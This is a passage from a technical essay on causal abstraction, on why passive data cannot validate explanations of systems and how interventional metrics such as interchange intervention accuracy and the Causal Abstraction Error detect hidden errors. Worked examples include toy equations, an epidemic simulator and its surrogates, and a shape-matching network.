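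A layer collapses into the one below when all models that share the lower-layer facts also share the higher-layer facts. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all models, no layer collapses. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one.

This clause creates no loophole for validity metrics, even though deterministic systems are themselves exceptional, because those metrics concern the step from layer 1 to layer 2. For that step, Bareinboim and colleagues have a stronger result with no exceptions: every model has a rival with the same layer 1 facts and different layer 2 facts. If the variables depend on one another in any way, the rival has a single hidden cause that sets all of them with the right joint probabilities, and nothing else in it has any effect. In the drug example,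 the rival has the same 74% and 32%, but the drug does nothing.

If the variables are unrelated, the rival contains an effect that never shows in undisturbed runs. In their example, half of patients get a treatment and half recover, independently. The rival adds a term to the equation for recovery that takes effect only when a patient is treated and two hidden coins show one particular mismatch. In undisturbed runs, patients get the treatment only when their coins match, so the term never takes effect. But treating everyone raises the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. The term works like the bracket m − 2x − 1.

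*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) points out that in a fully deterministic model with finitely many variables, layer 3 collapses into layer 2, so the complete set of experimental results determines every counterfactual. Determinism therefore lets us use interventions to find out what would have happened in a network running on a fixed input, but it doesn't let us determine the effects of interventions from passive data.

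Their main theorem restates the gap between layers 2 and 3 without measuring how common the exceptions are, since the answer could depend on the choice of measure. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests, run on ever more data, accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true and keeps the rate of false acceptances below a fixed bound. They prove that the models in which experiments settle all counterfactuals form a "meager" set, which is so small that no series of tests could verify that a system belongs to it. Their result for layers 1 and 2 is simpler. Without assumptions, the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones.

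Passive data therefore cannot confirm the assumptions needed to determine the effect of m on y. Suppose an assumption, together with the data, fixed that effect. A rival system with the same data but a different effect would have to violate the assumption. The data cannot distinguish the actual system from that rival, so they cannot show whether the assumption holds.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. It guarantees only that some rival exists. That rival may be far-fetched, like a single hidden cause behind everything, and someone with a network's complete code can rule out such a cause. The family with different values of c has no hidden causes, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular explanation is wrong, or that its errors would be large.

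### How much passive data leave open

Two papers from 2026 measure the gap. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures it in bits, as the length of the shortest program that could supply the missing answers. Its main example has a coin flip at the top and two layers, A and B, of k variables each. Every variable in layer A copies the coin. Each variable in layer B is 1 only if the coin and all the layer A variables connected to it are 1. Without interventions, every variable equals the coin, so the system shows all zeros half the time and all ones the other half, whatever the connections are.

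Interventions reveal the connections between layers A and B. Setting one layer A variable to 0 makes the layer B variables connected to it 0, while the others keep following the coin. Passive data carry no information about any of the k² possible connections. With k = 10, the system has 21 variables and 100 possible connections, so about 10³⁰ different systems look identical in passive data. If the connections are random, the chance of recovering them all from passive data is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, however large the sample. Ten interventions, one for each layer A variable, are enough to find every connection.

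Accepting approximate answers doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose we set a layer A variable to 0 and want the probability that a given layer B variable is then 0. The true answer is 1 if the two are connected and 1/2 if they are not. Both cases are equally likely given the passive data, so any guess is off by at least 1/4 on average.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a similar lower limit on error. Suppose two candidate models fit all the passive data but disagree on 40% of a set of interventions. A learner with only that data has to give the same answer whichever candidate is true. Wherever the candidates disagree, that answer is wrong under at least one of them, so the learner's error rates under the two candidates add up to at least 40%. Under at least one candidate, the learner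 is therefore wrong on at least 20% of the interventions. More data lower this limit only by ruling out candidates. If the candidates differ only in situations that never arise naturally, no amount of passive data lowers it.

An experimenter who can intervene is not bound by the limits of observational data. Khanzadeh and colleagues repeatedly choose an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, then discard those that predicted the result incorrectly. They stop when no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate agrees with it on all the allowed interventions.

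### When a known causal graph is enough

Researchers do draw sound causal conclusions from passive data, usually by using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose we knew that x affects y only through m. The equation for y would then contain m but not x, and only c = 1.5 removes x. Undisturbed runs would be enough to identify the equation, at least for values that m naturally takes.

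Emadi proves more generally that if the noise terms are independent, the graph is known and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, passive data determine the results of all interventions that set variables to fixed values. Without the last condition, called positivity, the conclusion can fail. The running example violates positivity because x = 1 and m = 10 never occur together. If the graph allows arrows to y from both x and m, c remains unknown.

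With hidden common causes, observational data can again fail to determine the effects of interventions. Emadi constructs systems in which the number of missing bits grows in proportion to the number of variables, even when the graph shows which pairs share a hidden cause. Information is also missing when the graph is unknown, even with positivity and faithfulness, and the main uncertainty is then the causal order. Ten variables have about 3.6 million possible orders, which leaves up to about 22 bits undetermined.

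An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that independent noise alone does not reveal the causal order. In one system, Z is a noisy copy of X, and Y is a noisy copy of Z. In another, the copying runs from Y to Z to X. Without intervention, both can produce the same distribution. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the first system and 0.5 in the second. This ambiguity does not arise in some restricted kinds of model. Ibeling and Icard cite linear models with independent, non-Gaussian noise, which researchers can always recover from passive data.

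The same approach extends to high-level models. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) prove a graphical criterion for when limited low-level data are enough to compute a high-level effect. Their method also covers value maps that merge states with different effects. In one example, they merge two cheap insurance plans, one with a 90% chance that the insurer approves a claim and the other with a 10% chance, and treat "choose a cheap plan" as a random choice between the two.

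The argument therefore fails whenever the graph is known from an independent source, such as the order of events or an earlier experiment. When researchers test an explanation, however, the graph is usually part of what is in doubt. Models A and B disagree about which arrows lead to y, so a metric that assumed model A's graph would be circular if it were used to confirm model A. For a program or a neural network, researchers know the order of computation and can record every variable, which removes two of the usual obstacles. The remaining obstacle is positivity, because each internal value is a fixed function of the earlier ones.

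### Reading the equations instead of running the system

Someone with a system's full code may not need experiments. For example, they can calculate from y = 1.5m + 0.5 that do(m = 10) gives y = 15.5. Bareinboim and colleagues make the general point that a complete set of equations and noise distributions is enough to compute every quantity in all three layers.

This is correct and consistent with the argument, which is about metrics that use only values recorded in undisturbed runs or in runs with chosen inputs. The equations contain more than those values. Replacing the equation for m with a constant and working out the result on paper is one way to carry out the intervention. Gradients similarly describe the response to a small change in m. With x held fixed, the derivative of y with respect to m is 1.5 in the system and 0 in model B, so a score that compared these derivatives would distinguish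 the two.

Even with the code, a proof may not cover a program's internal workings. Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input, but the specification may cover only inputs and outputs. Models A and B, for example, both meet one that requires y = 3x + 2. Researchers have the complete equations for large neural networks, but with billions of parameters, they can't work through them by hand. The practical way to find the effect of an internal value is to overwrite it and run the network.

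### What varied inputs can expose

Premise 2 concerns only some invalid models, and many others fail much simpler tests. The allowed interventions include doing nothing, so any difference in outputs when nothing is changed is an abstraction failure. Observational and functional metrics can therefore show that an explanation is wrong, although a perfect score cannot show that it is right.

Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, the same rate at which labels based on colour differed from them. Ordinary test pictures could not have revealed this, but edited pictures did, and they are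 also just inputs to the networks.

Méloux and colleagues used an error of this sort to study how much testing a metric needs. They used Tracr to build networks that rank the items in a list. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The faulty explanation was correct unless the first item was the smallest, in which case it ranked that item highest instead of lowest. This happens in one of every 15 random lists of 15 items, on average. They calculated that about 2.5 tests per list item, or 38 for a list of this length, give a 95% chance of catching the error. The high-level model contains only the items and their ranks, so choosing suitable lists is enough to trigger the error.

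How much testing it takes to find such an error depends on how rare the triggering inputs are. If an error shows in the output on one input in a thousand, testing a few thousand random inputs will probably reveal it, and a well-chosen input may reveal it at once. Model B's error, however, does not show in the output on any input.

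## Failures that stay hidden until something inside is changed

Model B wrongly omits the effect of m on y. Explanations can have other internal errors and still produce correct outputs. Méloux and colleagues built six small test cases around such errors. Each has a valid and an invalid version, which cannot be told apart by their outputs in runs without interventions.

Errors this well hidden had to be constructed deliberately. In the same benchmark's ten larger systems, nearly all the planted errors change the outputs. For example, one explanation of an adding circuit uses OR where the circuit uses XOR, so the explanation gets some sums wrong.

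The six cases differ in how much an experimenter has to do to find the error. In some, reading an internal value without changing anything is enough. In others, the experimenter has to set a variable that the explanation includes, or even one that it leaves out.

### A wrong value in the middle

In the case with two errors that cancel, the system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Under do(m = 6), z is 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. Comparing m in the two at any x other than 0 also reveals the error, without an intervention.

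A value map that multiplies m by 1.5 would make the explanation valid. It translates the low-level intervention do(m = 6) to do(m = 9), and the explanation then gives (2/3) × 9 + 3 = 9, the same output as the system. A researcher therefore has to choose the map before the test, because otherwise any mismatch of this kind could be dismissed as a change of units.

A similar error appears in one of the larger systems, the circuit that adds two two-bit numbers. The circuit adds the low bits first and passes a carry to the high bits. The invalid explanation inverts the carry and compensates in the next step, so every sum is still correct. For 1 + 1, the carry is 1 in the circuit and 0 in the explanation, and both give 2. Forcing the carry to 0 changes the circuit's answer to 0 but leaves the explanation's answer at 2. Again, reading the carry is enough to find the error, and a map that swaps the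 labels 0 and 1 would remove it.

### Wrong wiring

Reading internal values does not expose an explanation that gets every value right but is wrong about what causes what. One of the six cases is the running example, where the invalid explanation, model B, drops the arrow from m to y and adds one from x to y. Méloux and colleagues call this case "wrong causal direction", although no arrow in model B points backwards.

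In the reverse case, m has no effect on y, and model A is the invalid explanation. Here m is a spurious mediator, a variable that appears to pass on an influence but does not.

A barometer has the same structure as this system. Air pressure moves the needle and also affects the weather, so the needle's position is a good predictor of rain. Moving the needle by hand would not change the weather, though someone who mistook the needle for a cause would expect it to.

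The two wiring errors lead to opposite mistakes. Someone who believes in a spurious mediator will try to control y by changing m, but y won't change. Trusting model B leads people to treat m as safe to change, and they then find that y has changed too. Setting m to anything other than its natural value exposes either mistake.

### States that never occur

An explanation can have the right variables and connections between them but the wrong equation for values that never arise in undisturbed runs. In this case, x is 0 or 1, and m can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but undisturbed runs produce only m = 0 and m = 2. The system's output y is 1 when m is above 1.5, while the invalid explanation sets y to 1 when m is at least 1.

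| m | Occurs in undisturbed runs | y in the system | y in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 1 |

The thresholds disagree only at m = 1. Setting m to 3 misses the error, even though the system never produces that value on its own. Copying m from one undisturbed run into another also misses it, because those runs supply only 0 and 2.

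If nobody will ever set m to 1, the two thresholds are equally good, and the explanation is valid for the remaining interventions. But a fault can produce a value that no experimenter meant to set. Suppose a boiler normally runs at either 2 or 10 bar, and its alarm sounds above 8. A manual that gives the threshold as 4 matches every reading from normal operation. If a stuck valve then holds the pressure at 6, an operator who trusts the manual will wrongly expect the alarm to sound.

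### Influences the explanation leaves out

The error in each case so far involves a variable in the explanation. The errors in the remaining two cases involve unmapped variables, which the explanation treats as having no effect.

One example is an ecological model. The explanation uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which prey multiply and predators eat them, to predict the final populations from the initial ones. It omits the system's resource r, which multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr, where γ is the strength of the effect. If γ is 0, omitting r does no harm. Suppose instead that γ is 0.5, r is normally 0, and the equations correctly predict 100 prey. Setting r to 1 raises the actual number to 150, but the explanation still predicts 100.

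This failure stays hidden only while r is constant. If r switched between 0 and 1 without intervention, the same starting populations would sometimes lead to 100 prey and sometimes to 150, and an observational score would reflect the error. If r were always 1, the error could also stay hidden, because a modeller who fitted the equations to the counts might absorb the extra 50% into the birth rate. Méloux and colleagues call r a hidden confounder. That term usually means a common cause of two variables, but in their equation r affects only the final number of prey.

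The other case has a backup path. All its variables are 0 or 1, and the explanation is that x sets m and m sets y, so y = m. The system also contains a and b, which the explanation omits, and its true equation is

y = m OR (a XOR b).

The term a XOR b is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. In undisturbed runs both are 0, so the backup path never takes effect. When m is 0, changing a and b has these results:

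| a | b | a XOR b | y in the system | y in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failure appears only when m is 0 and exactly one of a and b is switched on. Switching on both hides it because the two changes cancel, and when m is 1, y is 1 whatever a and b are. So only two of the eight combinations of m, a and b reveal the backup path.

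An experimenter who tried every value of x and m, alone and together, would find no error, because the explanation is right about both. The error is the claim that no other variable matters, and testing that claim requires changing the other variables.

Changing unmapped variables one at a time can also miss failures. If the true equation were y = m OR (a AND b), the path would be exposed only by switching on both a and b. Changing one variable at a time catches the XOR circuit but misses this AND circuit, while always switching on every variable does the reverse. Catching both requires testing a mixture of combinations, and 20 unmapped binary variables have about a million.

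The table lists the six cases. In the hidden resource row, 0.5 and 100 are the illustrative values chosen above.

| Hidden error | System | Explanation | Intervention | Output: system, explanation | Least intrusive test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = (2/3)m + 3 | do(m = 6) | 9, 7 | Read m when x is not 0 |
| Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | do(m = 10) at x = 1 | 15.5, 5 | Set m to anything but 2x + 1 |
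| Spurious mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | do(m = 10) at x = 1 | 5, 15.5 | Set m to anything but 2x + 1 |
| Unreached state | y = 1 if m > 1.5 | y = 1 if m ≥ 1 | do(m = 1) | 0, 1 | Set m to exactly 1 |
| Hidden resource | prey = 100(1 + 0.5r) | prey = 100 | do(r = 1) | 150, 100 | Change r |
| Backup path | y = m OR (a XOR b) | y = m | do(a = 1) at m = 0, b = 0 | 1, 0 | Change a or b, but not both, while m is 0 |

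### An epidemic simulation and its surrogates

Researchers put the errors into these small systems on purpose, but ordinary model fitting can produce similar errors by accident, as Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) found in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*. A surrogate is a faster model used in place of a slow simulation, for example so that a government can compare many policies. In their experiments, the surrogates ran about three times as fast as the original simulation.

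The low-level model simulates an epidemic person by person. People occupy the cells of a square grid, and each is susceptible, infected or recovered. At every time step, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability

1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α = 0.2 and two infected neighbours, the probability of infection is 36%. Infected people recover with a fixed probability per step, and recovered people can become susceptible again. A lockdown sets α to 0 for five time steps and then restores it.

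A surrogate predicts only how many people are in each of the three groups at each step, so the value map is a simple count. The team compared three kinds:

- **Equations.** The standard differential equations for such a disease, which assume that everyone mixes with everyone else.
- **Recurrent network.** A neural network that processes the epidemic step by step and carries a memory forward.
- **Hybrid.** A recurrent network that takes the output of the equations as its input.

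The chance of infection between two neighbours differs from the infection rate for a whole population, so each surrogate comes with another small network that learns to convert the simulation's parameters into the surrogate's own. The equations have nothing to train, so in that family only this network is trained.

The team trained every surrogate in two ways. One training set contained 1,000 simulated epidemics with random parameters, random numbers of initial infections and no lockdowns. The other, of the same size, also included epidemics with a lockdown that began somewhere between steps 5 and 10. They then tested all the surrogates on new epidemics without lockdowns, and on a new mixture of epidemics with and without them. The final version of the work, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), reports these median squared errors over five rounds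 of training:

| Surrogate | Training epidemics | Error without lockdowns | Error with lockdowns included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | No lockdowns | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Equations | Lockdowns included | 1.84 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network | No lockdowns | 0.29 | 4.94 |
| Recurrent network | Lockdowns included | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid | No lockdowns | 0.25 | 1.85 |
| Hybrid | Lockdowns included | 0.36 | 0.34 |

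In all three families, the surrogate trained without lockdowns did better than the one trained with them when the test epidemics had no lockdowns, but far worse when the test included them. Anyone who picked a surrogate for planning lockdowns by comparing errors on epidemics without them would have picked the wrong one in every family.

The ratios in the table are more trustworthy than the absolute values. Dyer and colleagues' 2023 formula divides the squared error by the square of the population, so no score could exceed 2. Two of the scores do, so the printed scale must be wrong. On the test with lockdowns, training without lockdowns made the error about 14 times as large for the recurrent network, 5.5 times for the hybrid and 2.7 times for the equations.

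Some of these errors would have changed a decision. In the simulation, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none, so an accurate surrogate should rank "no lockdown" last. The recurrent network trained without lockdowns never did so in five rounds of training, and in one round it ranked "no lockdown" first. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" first, although the equations failed to rank it last in two of five rounds. Dyer and colleagues suggest that future work could score surrogates by whether they rank policies in the right order.

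In one example, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown beginning at step 7 would briefly raise infections, and that the epidemic would then continue much as it would have without the lockdown. A lockdown also sets the infection rate in the hybrid's equations to 0, so the equations only allow the number of infected people to fall. The predicted rise must therefore have come from the recurrent network on top, which had never been trained on a curve interrupted in this way.

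The 2024 version adds an experiment on an ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves, into which the experimenter can introduce bears. Until then, the number of bears is always 0, like the resource r in the small ecological case. Surrogates trained without bears again did better than those trained with them on runs without bears, and worse on the test that included bears. On that test, their error was about 25% higher for the hybrid, twice as high for the recurrent network and nearly five times as high for the equations. The last figure is rough because the equations' scores varied widely between rounds of training.

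### Why "observational" is the wrong word

Dyer and colleagues call training on epidemics without lockdowns "observational" and training on epidemics with them "interventional". In a footnote to the 2023 version, they admit that both names are misnomers. The experimenters set the parameters and the number of initial infections even for the epidemics without lockdowns, so both training sets come from interventions. They kept the names because only the interventional set contains the policies of interest, and the observational set involves no intervention once the program is running. The 2024 version uses the same names but omits the footnote.

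The score in the test without lockdowns is a functional metric, not an observational one, because it sets the starting conditions of each run and keeps only the outputs. The test covered a wide range of deliberately chosen inputs and still ranked the wrong surrogate higher.

In the causal graph of the simulation, α has a separate copy for each time step (α₁, α₂ and so on). Without a lockdown, every copy takes the value the experimenter chooses at the start, so α₇ − α₁ is 0, just as m − 2x − 1 is 0 in every undisturbed run of the running example. Adding any multiple of α₇ − α₁ to a surrogate's predictions would not change them for these runs. A lockdown at step 7 sets α₇ to 0 whatever the starting value. If that value is 0.2, adding 1,000 times the difference would lower the predicted number of infections by 200 during the lockdown. Testing the surrogate on more epidemics without lockdowns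 could not reveal the change, however varied their starting conditions.

We could also treat the whole schedule of α values as an input instead of as part of the system. A lockdown would then be an unusual input, and a functional metric computed over many schedules would detect the error without any internal change. This makes the error easier to find than the one in model B, which appears only if the experimenter can change m directly.

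### Abstraction failure or poor generalisation

A sceptic could say this is nothing new, because machine learning models often perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, as the surrogates did here.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar problem in a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. Different pairs of β and D can give the same growth rate, so they fit the early data equally well. For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.15 with D = 20 days both give growth of 0.1 per day. But under the standard equations with lasting immunity, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. In the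 paper, models with identical fits predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists, according to the paper, deal with this by testing forecasts and using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

In that example, the two predictions separate as the outbreak goes on, and comparing them with the case counts reveals which is closer, without anyone intervening. Waiting does not reveal the lockdown error, because a surrogate can correctly predict the full course of every epidemic without a lockdown and still be wrong about every epidemic with one.

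The lockdown error is an abstraction failure under the formal definition, because a lockdown is an allowed intervention, and running the simulation and then counting people gives a different answer from running the surrogate. The definition does not specify a cause. For two of the three families, the recurrent network and the hybrid, the cause can reasonably be called poor generalisation. Both had similar errors on the two tests once their training included lockdowns, so their design could represent the effect of a lockdown, but the original training data contained no examples of one.

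For the equations, training with lockdowns reduced error on the test with lockdowns from 2.24 to 0.82 but raised error on ordinary epidemics from 0.44 to 1.84. Dyer and colleagues describe this increase as minor, which is fair for the other two families but not for the equations, whose error rose fourfold. It probably rose because the equations assume a fully mixed population, so no parameters let them match a disease that spreads between neighbours on a grid. If so, more data would not help, and the high-level model itself would have to change.

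The better surrogates are also untested on other kinds of lockdown. Every lockdown in their training and testing stopped infection completely, began between steps 5 and 10 and lasted the same length of time. The scores in the table do not cover a partial lockdown that halved α, or one that began at step 30. Dyer and colleagues prove a bound on how often a surrogate can be badly wrong, but it is loose and applies only to interventions drawn from the chosen mixture. The chance that the KL divergence for a random intervention exceeds ε is at most the average cross-entropy divided by ε. For the best hybrid that average is about 1,990, so the bound is uninformative for any ε below 1,990.

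Scoring surrogates on undisturbed runs remains common. *ABM-UDE* (2026) compares ways of training a surrogate for another person-by-person epidemic simulation, using 100 random seeds of a single scenario. The best method has a squared error of 2.93, against 16.85 for the baseline. The paper presents the surrogate's speed as "enabling rapid counterfactual evaluation", but the error measures only how well the surrogate reproduces that one scenario, not how it would respond to a policy the scenario does not contain. The paper leaves further scenarios to future work.

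In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), other researchers extend the interventional approach to surrogates that treat whole countries as single agents. In their proof-of-concept example, citizens vote on how much their country pollutes, and the high-level model replaces them with countries that respond to one another. The paper suggests such surrogates could help when the low-level model is a black box that cannot simulate new interventions. A surrogate would be most useful there, but nobody could check its answers against the low-level model.

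## Interventional metrics and how they performed when tested

Researchers who can intervene on the low-level model can measure abstraction failures directly. For an intervention i, the error is the distance between the results of intervene-then-translate and translate-then-intervene:

error(i) = D( τ( L(do(i)) ), H( do(τ(i)) ) )

D can be any distance, such as the absolute difference between two numbers, a score of 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, or a divergence between two distributions.

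An interventional metric combines many such errors into one score. Its designer chooses which interventions to try, which variables to compare and how to combine the errors, and each choice affects which failures the metric can find.

### Worst case or average

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) scores an explanation by its largest error across a set of tests. Each test sets one group of high-level variables and compares the two models' distributions for another group, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric, always finite variant of KL divergence. A low score guarantees that the explanation does not fail badly on any of the tests.

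The guarantee holds only if every test is run. With ten high-level variables, there are 57,002 ways to choose a group to set and a separate group to compare, and with twenty there are about 3.5 billion. Zennaro and colleagues point out that setting only the direct causes of each variable reduces this to one test per variable. Their method also assumes that every variable has finitely many values, so it can handle temperatures and voltages only if they are rounded first.

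Méloux and colleagues use the average error instead of the worst error because it is easier to estimate from a sample. If 30 random interventions reveal no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten interventions would fail. But these tests give no upper bound on the worst error.

If every intervention has a nonzero chance of being selected, the average error is 0 exactly when the largest error is 0, so an abstraction that is perfect by one score is also perfect by the other. For imperfect abstractions, the two scores can differ widely, as they did for model B when only one test in a hundred changed m.

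Choosing between abstractions by their worst-case score can also give poor results. In one experiment, Zennaro and colleagues looked for the best way to map a twelve-variable model of lung cancer onto a model with three variables: environment, genes and cancer. They wanted to predict cancer under three settings of the environment, for which the small model gave probabilities of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. When the search minimised the worst error over all causal interventions, the chosen map gave 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438. When it considered only interventions on direct causes, the map gave 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807. The average gap from the small model's probabilities was 0.25 in the first search and 0.15 in the second, because covering more interventions led to a compromise that made the cancer predictions less accurate.

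A trivial high-level model, with one variable that has only one value, makes no false predictions, so its consistency error is 0 under either way of combining errors. Zennaro and colleagues therefore also measure how much information an abstraction loses.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) looks for the abstraction that does best under the least favourable distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. This criterion falls between the average case and the worst case. A larger distance protects more against conditions that the data represented poorly.

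### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers typically evaluate explanations of neural networks with interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. They copy neuron values from another run, so a researcher who thinks that four neurons record whether two shapes match doesn't need to know which four numbers stand for "match".

Each test of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the low-level model on the source and records the values of the neurons being tested, then runs it on the base with those neurons set to the recorded values. The researcher does the same in the high-level model, using the variable those neurons are thought to represent. IIA is the proportion of tests in which the two models give the same output.

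In the running example, let the base be x = 1 and the source be x = 4, so the source run has m = 9. Copying 9 into the base run gives y = 1.5 × 9 + 0.5 = 14 in the low-level model and in model A, but y stays at 5 in model B. If the base and source each range over 0, 1, 2 and 3, model A matches on all 16 pairs, while model B matches only on the four where base and source are the same, giving it an IIA of 25%.

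Even that 25% is an overestimate, since copying a run's own value back into it changes nothing. As Geiger and colleagues note, IIA measured only on pairs that match a run with itself equals output accuracy. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes the related criticism that IIA, as a single overall figure, does not show where the failures are.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In their explanation, one variable for each pair records whether that pair matches, and the output compares the two variables. Each of these two variables corresponds to four neurons in the first layer.

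Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". The researcher copies the first pair's four neurons from a run in which that pair was a square and a pentagon. According to the explanation, neither pair now matches, so the answer should become "true", and it does. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source. Copying both variables from different sources gives 531,441 combinations. The network's output matches the explanation's prediction on all of them.

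### Why copying misses a wrong intermediate value

IIA requires the researcher to specify which neurons belong to which variable, but not what their values mean. As Geiger and colleagues describe, the meanings come from running both models on the same input and treating the resulting values as translations of each other.

That rule hides the error in the case where the system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, and the explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Take any base and the source x = 3:

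| | Value of m copied from the source | Output z |
|---|---|---|
| System | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Explanation | 9 | (2/3) × 9 + 3 = 9 |

For a general source s, the system outputs 2s + 3 and the explanation outputs (2/3)(3s) + 3, which is the same, so IIA is 100%. Writing 6 into both models would reveal the error, because the explanation would then return 7. But copying gives each model its own version of m instead of the same number, and the explanation's second equation is designed to undo the mistake in its first.

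Copying cannot distinguish the system from any of the rival models built earlier from an invertible function g. It gives f(h(s)) in the system and f(g⁻¹(g(h(s)))) in the rival, and these are equal for every such g.

Whether this is a defect depends on the claim being tested. IIA in effect tests the explanation with a map that multiplies m by 1.5, under which the explanation is valid. A researcher who only wants to know whether some part of a network plays the role of m has no reason to care about its units. But someone who has already fixed the map and plans to write particular values into the system needs to know that the explanation gives the wrong result.

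Copying is further limited to values that arise in undisturbed runs, whichever map is used, so it can never set m to 1 in the case where m is naturally 0 or 2. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows more generally that interchange tests check constructive abstraction only on the states that copying can assemble. IIA also compares only outputs, so if the explanation is wrong about how m affects another internal variable, IIA misses the mistake unless it reaches the output.

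### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), a metric that avoids these limits. The researcher fixes the map beforehand, including the meaning of each value. Tests can then set a variable to any value in its range, whether or not the system would ever produce it.

In the top-down form, a test starts with the high-level model:

1. Draw a random number of high-level variables to set, then choose that many at random.
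2. Draw a value for each, with every value in its range equally likely.
3. Use the map in reverse to find low-level values that correspond to these, and choose among them at random.
4. Run both models, translate the low-level result and measure the distance.

The bottom-up form of CAE draws the low-level intervention first and translates it upward, so it needs no reverse map. In both forms, CAE is the average distance over many tests. Setting several variables at once matters because some errors appear only then.

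The top-down and bottom-up forms of CAE agree on which abstractions have zero error, but can give different scores to the rest. In one of the benchmark's systems, a gene network, a signal has level 0, 1 or 2, and is "active" in the explanation only at level 2. Suppose an explanation had an error of 1 whenever the signal was active and 0 otherwise. The signal would be active in half of the top-down tests, giving an average error of 1/2. In bottom-up tests with equally likely levels, it would be active a third of the time, giving 1/3. A CAE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher drew the interventions.

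A metric's result also depends on whether it averages before or after comparing. A high-level model that merges the two cheap insurance plans from the earlier example, with approval rates of 90% and 10%, might predict 50%. That prediction matches the average over the plans exactly but is wrong by 40 percentage points for each plan. Zennaro and colleagues' measure that starts from high-level interventions averages first, and they prove that it never exceeds their bottom-up measure. CAE compares first, so its top-down form also detects the difference between the plans.

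Researchers sometimes explain a system in stages, for example from transistors to logic gates and then to a processor's instructions. Méloux and colleagues prove that the overall CAE is at most the sum of the CAEs of the stages, provided that the interventions at the different levels are compatible and the distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If two stages had errors of 0.02 and 0.03, the overall error would be at most 0.05. They list this as an advantage over the earlier measures, although Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar inequality for theirs.

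### Disturbing the variables an explanation leaves out

The tests described so far change only variables the explanation includes. Full CAE adds the unmapped-variable test. With a probability the researcher chooses, a test also overwrites every unmapped variable with random values before running the low-level model. The high-level model stays the same, because the explanation treats those variables as having no effect. If they do have an effect, the two models' outputs diverge and the error rises.

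In the backup path example, the explanation is y = m, but the system computes y = m OR (a XOR b). Suppose each test sets m to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and half the tests also give a and b random values. An error occurs only when m is 0, the test randomizes a and b, and exactly one of them ends up at 1. Each condition has a probability of 1/2, so the average error is 1/8, or 0.125. It would be 0.25 if every test randomized a and b, and 0 if none did.

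Each unmapped binary variable gets its own random value, so the test can also detect a path that needs both a and b on. It would rarely trigger a path that needs many variables on at once.

The type of disturbance also limits what the test can find. Méloux and colleagues add Gaussian noise to continuous variables and −1, 0 or 1 to integers. If an unmapped counter normally stays at 0 and affects the output only above 5, changes that small would never reveal its effect.

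Deciding which variables to disturb is harder. The explanation of the hand-built shape network includes neurons in the first layer but leaves out two later layers that the signal passes through. Overwriting those layers with noise would change the network's answer, even though the explanation is correct by Geiger and colleagues' definition. That definition covers only interventions that set the whole group of neurons behind a high-level variable, so the unmapped-variable test checks an additional claim.

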